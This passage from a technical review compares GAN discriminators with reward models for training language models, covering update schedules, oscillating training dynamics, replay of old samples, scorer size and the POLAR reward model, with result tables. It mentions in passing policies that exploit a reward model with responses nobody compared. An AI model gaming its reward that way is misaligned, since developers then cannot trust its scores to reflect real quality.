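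### Update schedules and the supply of data

Goodfellow and colleagues updated their discriminator once for each generator step. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2019), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, updated theirs twice. Their model, BigGAN, generated photographs of everyday objects and animals, and was the largest-scale GAN trained at the time. With 2,048 images per batch, training collapsed late, after about 732,000 steps for one version and about 295,000 for a version with wider layers. Brock and colleagues used the weights saved just before the collapse. They could prevent the collapse by constraining the discriminator more tightly, but this made the images much worse.

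Labeling images as real or generated takes no human effort, but the supply of real images is limited. BigGAN's discriminator, described earlier, memorized its training images and performed near chance on new ones. When Brock and colleagues trained on a collection of 292 million images instead, training stayed stable. GAD's data is similarly limited. The student can generate as many responses as the developers want, but the discriminator sees the same set of about 200,000 teacher responses on every pass.

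Human comparisons are scarcer. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 of them, collected while it practiced. The InstructGPT team trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts and then froze it. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) describes the preference datasets behind InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Meta's Llama 2 as constantly updated, because each round of training moves the policy towards responses that the old data covers badly. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the paper overstates how much that dataset was updated. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that each further round helps less than the one before.

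The quantities have since grown, though not everywhere. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare their POLAR reward models with several others.

| Reward model | Preference data |
|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward | Over 2.4 million samples, labeled by people and by AI systems |
| WorldPM-72B | About 15 million pairs from public forums, then 100,000 from a curated dataset |
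| POLAR | 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people ranked |

Dou and colleagues give 80,000 pairs for another family, Skywork-Reward, in one place and about 40 million in another, so the comparison is rough. WorldPM shows that preference data can be cheap if developers use existing comparisons instead of commissioning new ones. But in its data, forum users compared other users' posts, not responses from the policy that the reward model would later score.

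A mismatch between the responses a reward model is trained on and the ones it scores can matter more than the number of comparisons. Kutalev and Markoff trained a reward model on responses from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models, then tested it on pairs written by their own model. It agreed with human raters 56% of the time, barely above chance. Where raters had preferred the shorter of two summaries, it agreed only 34% of the time, so it had apparently learned to favor longer ones.

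They then trained their 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on three sets of comparisons and had people compare the results with the original model.

| Comparisons | Where the responses came from | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Mostly unlike the model's own writing | 57% |
| 380,000 | Several datasets, filtered for text the model could have written | 64% |
| 11,000 | The model itself | 64% |

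The filter kept a pair only if both responses were about as predictable to the model as its own. The smallest set did as well as one 35 times its size, and it was the only one that didn't make the model worse at any of the ten types of task. But Kutalev and Markoff also gave it other advantages by keeping only pairs on which three raters agreed and training for six passes instead of one or two. DPO has no separate reward model, so the experiment tests the data rather than a scorer.

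A discriminator gets relevant data automatically, since every batch contains the newest samples from the model it scores. For a reward model, somebody has to judge those samples first. Keeping the data relevant is the strongest practical reason to update a reward model as often as a GAN updates its discriminator, but frequent updates also cause a problem.

### Why GAN updates can go in circles

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) built a very small GAN in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* to show how training can fail to settle. Every real sample is the number 0. The generator has one weight, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator also has one weight, ψ, and scores a sample x as ψx, with high scores here meaning "fake". In the simplest version, the generator tries to lower θψ and the discriminator tries to raise it. With a step size of η, the updates are

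$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + \eta\,\theta$$

Training is finished only when both weights are 0. Suppose it starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0.

1. The generator's output lies to the right of the real data, so the discriminator increases ψ to give it a higher fake score.
2. The growing ψ pushes θ down towards 0.
3. When θ reaches 0, the generator is perfect, but ψ is now at its largest, so the generator overshoots to the left.
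4. The discriminator lowers ψ until it turns negative, which pushes the generator back to the right, and the process repeats.

With η = 0.1, one lap takes about 63 steps. What happens over many laps depends on the order of the updates. If both networks move at the same time, each responding to the other's old position, the new squared distance from the goal is

$$(\theta - \eta\psi)^2 + (\psi + \eta\theta)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(\theta^2 + \psi^2)$$

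*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) derives this growth factor. For η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, so after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. With a smaller step size, the distance still grows, but more slowly.

If the networks are updated in turn, so that the discriminator is updated against the generator's new position, the distance no longer grows. In the example it always stays within 3% of its starting value, so the two weights still never reach 0, although their average over time does. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends this bound on the distance to games with many weights and observes that GAN engineers mostly use alternating updates in practice.

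Updating the discriminator more often does not help much. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with any fixed number of small discriminator steps per generator step, the alternating updates neither shrink nor magnify a small disturbance. In their experiments, the updates cycled stably with no sign of convergence.

A penalty on the discriminator's slope does help. If the penalty shrinks ψ by 2% at each step, the distance falls to roughly 0.6 of its starting value after 100 steps, even with simultaneous updates, instead of growing to 1.64 times that value. Gradient penalties therefore serve a second purpose in GANs, besides keeping the generator's gradient well behaved. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) proves that circling occurs, and that a penalty stops it, for a GAN whose discriminator compares real and generated samples in pairs, as GAD's does.

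### Whether text policies circle too

The tiny GAN circles because nothing flattens the discriminator's slope. All the real data lie at 0, where the score is 0 whatever ψ is. When the generator also outputs 0, the discriminator's loss is the same for every ψ, so a steep slope stays steep. Mescheder and colleagues note that this happens when data lie on a thin surface, as images do. When the data and the generator's samples both spread over the whole space, earlier work had proved that training settles if it starts close enough to the solution.

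A language model gives every response some probability, which puts it nearer the safe case. In the two-response example, experts write answer A 80% of the time. One weight sets the policy's log-odds of writing A, and another sets A's lead over B in the discriminator's score. Both train on exact average gradients, with no KL penalty. Near the point where the policy matches the experts, the two weights still circle that point, but each lap shrinks the oscillation to about a tenth of its size. Once the policy matches the experts, A wins as many of the discriminator's training pairs as B does, so any remaining lead in the score raises the discriminator's loss, and training removes it.

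That correction depends on the experts and the policy writing the same responses. They do so constantly when there are only two possible answers, but almost never when responses are 400 tokens long, and a discriminator can then tell expert responses from policy responses without ever seeing a pair that contradicts it. So circling is possible for text, but neither the tiny GAN nor the two-response example predicts how much of it a real run will have. Ma and colleagues saw GAD's discriminator dip below chance six times in 748 updates, which is consistent with the policy briefly learning faster than its scorer but doesn't establish a cycle. BigGAN's collapse isn't evidence of a cycle either, since its images broke down instead of swinging back and forth.

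### Refitting to a fixed target

Now suppose the scorer's correct value doesn't depend on the model it trains. Let the discriminator's single weight become a reward model's, with a target ψ\* that human judgments determine. If each step of 0.1 reduces the squared error, the update is

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - 0.1\,(\psi - \psi^*)$$

and the error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 every time. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% of it remains. Because the policy has no influence on ψ\*, the loop that causes the circling is missing.

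This makes refitting a reward model look easier than it is. The factor of 0.9 assumes that every step provides the same amount of information, but pairs that contain both answers become rare when the policy nearly always writes the same one. The target stays the same, but the reward model can take much longer to reach it. Suppose raters prefer A 75% of the time and the step size is again 0.1. Near the target, halving the error takes about 115 steps if the policy writes A 20% of the time, about 390 if it writes A 95% of the time, and about 18,500 if it writes B only once in 1,000 responses.

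The calculation also assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons. A real reward model converges to whatever fits the comparisons it has, including their noise, and more steps on the same data lead to overfitting. The calculation uses only one weight, so it doesn't capture how correcting one response's score in a large network changes the scores of others. It also leaves out responses that nobody has compared, which a policy tends to produce when it exploits a reward model. ψ\* includes any mistake that raters consistently make.

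So as long as the raters' standard stays the same, retraining a reward model avoids the risk in a GAN that the generator and discriminator can keep adapting to each other without ever settling. It has the usual problems of supervised learning: too few examples, examples from the wrong distribution, and wrong labels.

### Keeping old samples

Another way to steady a GAN's discriminator is to keep showing it old samples. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues at Apple, 2016) describes the method. Their network made computer-rendered pictures of eyes look like photographs, so that other software could learn from them to estimate where a person is looking. A discriminator compared the refined pictures with real ones.

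Shrivastava and colleagues warned that if a discriminator trains only on the latest refined pictures, training can diverge and the refining network can reintroduce flaws that the discriminator no longer detects. They therefore stored refined pictures in a buffer of fixed size. Half of the generated pictures in each discriminator batch came from the current network and half from the buffer, and after every step new pictures replaced some of the stored ones at random. They reasoned that a refined picture is fake no matter when the network made it, so the discriminator should recognize all of them as fake.

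Ma and colleagues at Meta applied the idea to GAD in September 2026. They drew half of each 256-comparison discriminator batch from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons. Each pooled comparison contains a prompt, the teacher's response and a response from an earlier version of the student. These old comparisons replace new ones, so training the discriminator takes no extra compute. The student still trains only on its newest responses.

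The reasoning resembles Apple's. If the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, a discriminator shown only refusals is no longer trained to penalize invented facts, although the student could easily return to them. The pool keeps examples of invented facts in the discriminator's training data.

The table gives scores averaged over four test sets, on the same scale as the earlier GAD results.

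| Student and judge | SeqKD | GAD | GAD with old samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judged by Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judged by Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

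The gains over plain GAD range from 1.0 to 2.0 points. For the Qwen student under the first two judges, using old samples improved on GAD by more than GAD had improved on SeqKD. The improvement over GAD appeared on all four test sets with every student and judge. Ma and colleagues caution that these 24 comparisons share prompts and reference answers, so they are not independent. They trained each student three times with each method.

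The evidence about stability is more limited. In the one run that Ma and colleagues monitored, using old samples reduced the number of times the discriminator's accuracy dipped below chance from six to one and raised its lowest accuracy from 41% to 46%, but its average accuracy hardly changed. Each discriminator also judged a different student, so the steadier accuracy could be due to the student as much as to the discriminator.

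Ma and colleagues had both discriminators score the same eight responses to each of 128 prompts to see whether they had learned different things. The average rank correlation was 0.80, so their rankings mostly agreed, but they would have pushed a student in somewhat different directions. This does not prove that the difference between the discriminators caused the better answers.

The pool covers only about 16 of the 748 training steps at a time, so it cannot train the discriminator on a flaw that disappeared 100 steps ago. Apple's buffer discards pictures at random, so a few can stay in it much longer. Damping the cycle in the tiny GAN doesn't explain the benefit either, because old samples there would make the discriminator respond partly to where the generator used to be, and the delay would make the swings grow. A more likely explanation is that the extra samples reduce random error by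 more than they bias the discriminator's target.

Apple's justification for keeping old data has to be modified before it applies to preference labels. The label "fake" stays true because a picture's source never changes, but it is a poor guide to quality. The discriminator is still trained to penalize an old picture from the refining network even if the picture is as good as a photograph. A stored human comparison also stays true, and it records a judgment about the responses themselves. Reward-model developers therefore have a better reason than GAN engineers to keep old data. They also don't need a 16-step cutoff, as long as the standard of judgment stays the same.

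The assumption that anything the model wrote earlier should lose does not carry over to reward models. An old response may be better than a new one, for instance if the policy has since begun to exploit the reward model. If developers stored old responses and marked them all as losers, they would be labeling part of their preference data by source rather than quality.

### Whether the scorer should be larger than the policy

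Kutalev and Markoff argue from experience with GANs that a reward model should be larger than the policy, and certainly not smaller. They compare the reward model to a discriminator because it has to tell better responses from worse ones, and they say a discriminator should be larger or smarter than its generator. They did not test this. Their own reward model was the fine-tuned policy with small adapter layers and a scoring layer added, so the two were about the same size.

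GAN practice does not support the rule they draw from it. The standard BigGAN fits the rule, with 88.0 million parameters in its discriminator and 70.4 million in its generator. But Brock and colleagues got better images from a deeper version with 34.6 million parameters in its discriminator and 50.4 million in its generator. Shrivastava and colleagues weakened their discriminator by letting it see only small patches of each picture, because a strong one led the refining network to exaggerate certain features. In GAD, using a larger discriminator lowered the student's score.

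Even if the rule held for GANs, the reason for it would not apply to reward models, which need to score responses accurately but don't have to stay balanced with the policy. Judging a response can take less ability than writing one. The InstructGPT team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with up to 175 billion.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models work better but that the size of the policy made little difference, so the important factor was the reward model's absolute size.

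#### POLAR's small reward models

POLAR is a counterexample. Dou and colleagues call their reward model a "policy discriminator", so it also bears on what counts as a discriminator. They gathered text from 184 language models and model checkpoints and trained the scorer in two stages.

1. In pre-training, one model writes two continuations of a passage and another model writes a third. The scorer reads one of the first model's continuations as a reference and learns to score that model's other continuation above the outsider's.
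2. In fine-tuning, people rank three responses to a prompt. With the best response as the reference, the scorer learns to score the second-best above the worst.

When POLAR scores a policy's response during reinforcement learning, it also reads a reference answer that a strong model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, wrote for the same prompt.

Dou and colleagues trained four policies with PPO against each of seven reward models. The table shows the average score on 20 benchmarks.

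| Reward model | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 56.5 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 57.8 | 48.1 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 58.1 | 47.7 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 57.9 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 66.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 58.3 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| WorldPM-72B | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
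| POLAR-1.8B | 62.6 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| POLAR-7B | 63.2 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.5 |

The 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR beat a reward model 40 times its size with every policy. It also raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter policy, which is about 18 times its size, by 4 points. A scorer therefore doesn't have to be larger than the policy to improve it.

The table still gives some evidence that size matters. Within each family, the larger reward model gave the better policy in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the exception was small. The two Skywork models, however, differ in base model as well as size. Dou and colleagues also trained five smaller versions of POLAR, with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that pre-training loss fell steadily as size increased. According to their fitted curve, a scorer ten times larger has a loss about 9% lower.

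POLAR outperforms larger reward models because of how it was trained and the input it receives. Dou and colleagues removed these two advantages in turn, using InternLM3-8B as the policy.

| Version | 1.8B scorer | 7B scorer |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Without the special pre-training | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Without pre-training or reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The bottom row is an ordinary reward model trained on the same human rankings. The 1.8-billion-parameter version did worse than every rival in the previous table, and the 7-billion version did better than all of them except WorldPM. Among ordinary reward models, then, the larger size added about 2 points. Reference answers helped POLAR, but its rivals did better without them, probably because nobody had trained them to use one. The references did not account for the whole gain by themselves, since fine-tuning the InternLM3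 policy directly on them barely changed its average score.

A small scorer can also take a lot of compute to train. Pre-training POLAR-7B on 3.6 trillion tokens took 175 hours on 912 high-end GPUs. Training it on human rankings afterward took half an hour on 16 GPUs.

POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B predicted human choices about equally well, yet the Llama policy scored 3.6 points higher when trained with POLAR-7B. Developers who choose a reward model's size by its accuracy on a test set of human comparisons can therefore underestimate how much a larger one would improve the policy.

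#### What kind of scorer POLAR is

POLAR learns whether two texts come from the same model, whichever model that is. Despite its name, it differs from a GAN discriminator, which learns to separate one particular model's output from reference data. POLAR's pre-training data include text from the original versions of three of the four policies, but none of these models always supplies the text that should score lower. Its weights then stay fixed during reinforcement learning.

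The pre-training labels still record only where a text came from, and the scorer learned little about quality from them alone. Before fine-tuning, the 1.8-billion-parameter version agreed with human choices 66.3% of the time, hardly more than the 65.5% for a general-purpose measure of text similarity. After fine-tuning on human rankings, it reached 74.0%. As in APO, source labels were useful mainly as a supplement to human judgments.

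Like a discriminator, POLAR also tends to reward responses that resemble the reference. Dou and colleagues asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" and supplied a one-sentence reference answer with the correct count, three. POLAR-7B gave an exact copy of the reference a score of 0.69 and a reworded version −1.34. A response that kept the reference's wording but gave a wrong count scored −9.52. A response that spelled out the word and counted correctly scored −6.48, closer to the wrong answer's score than to the reference's.
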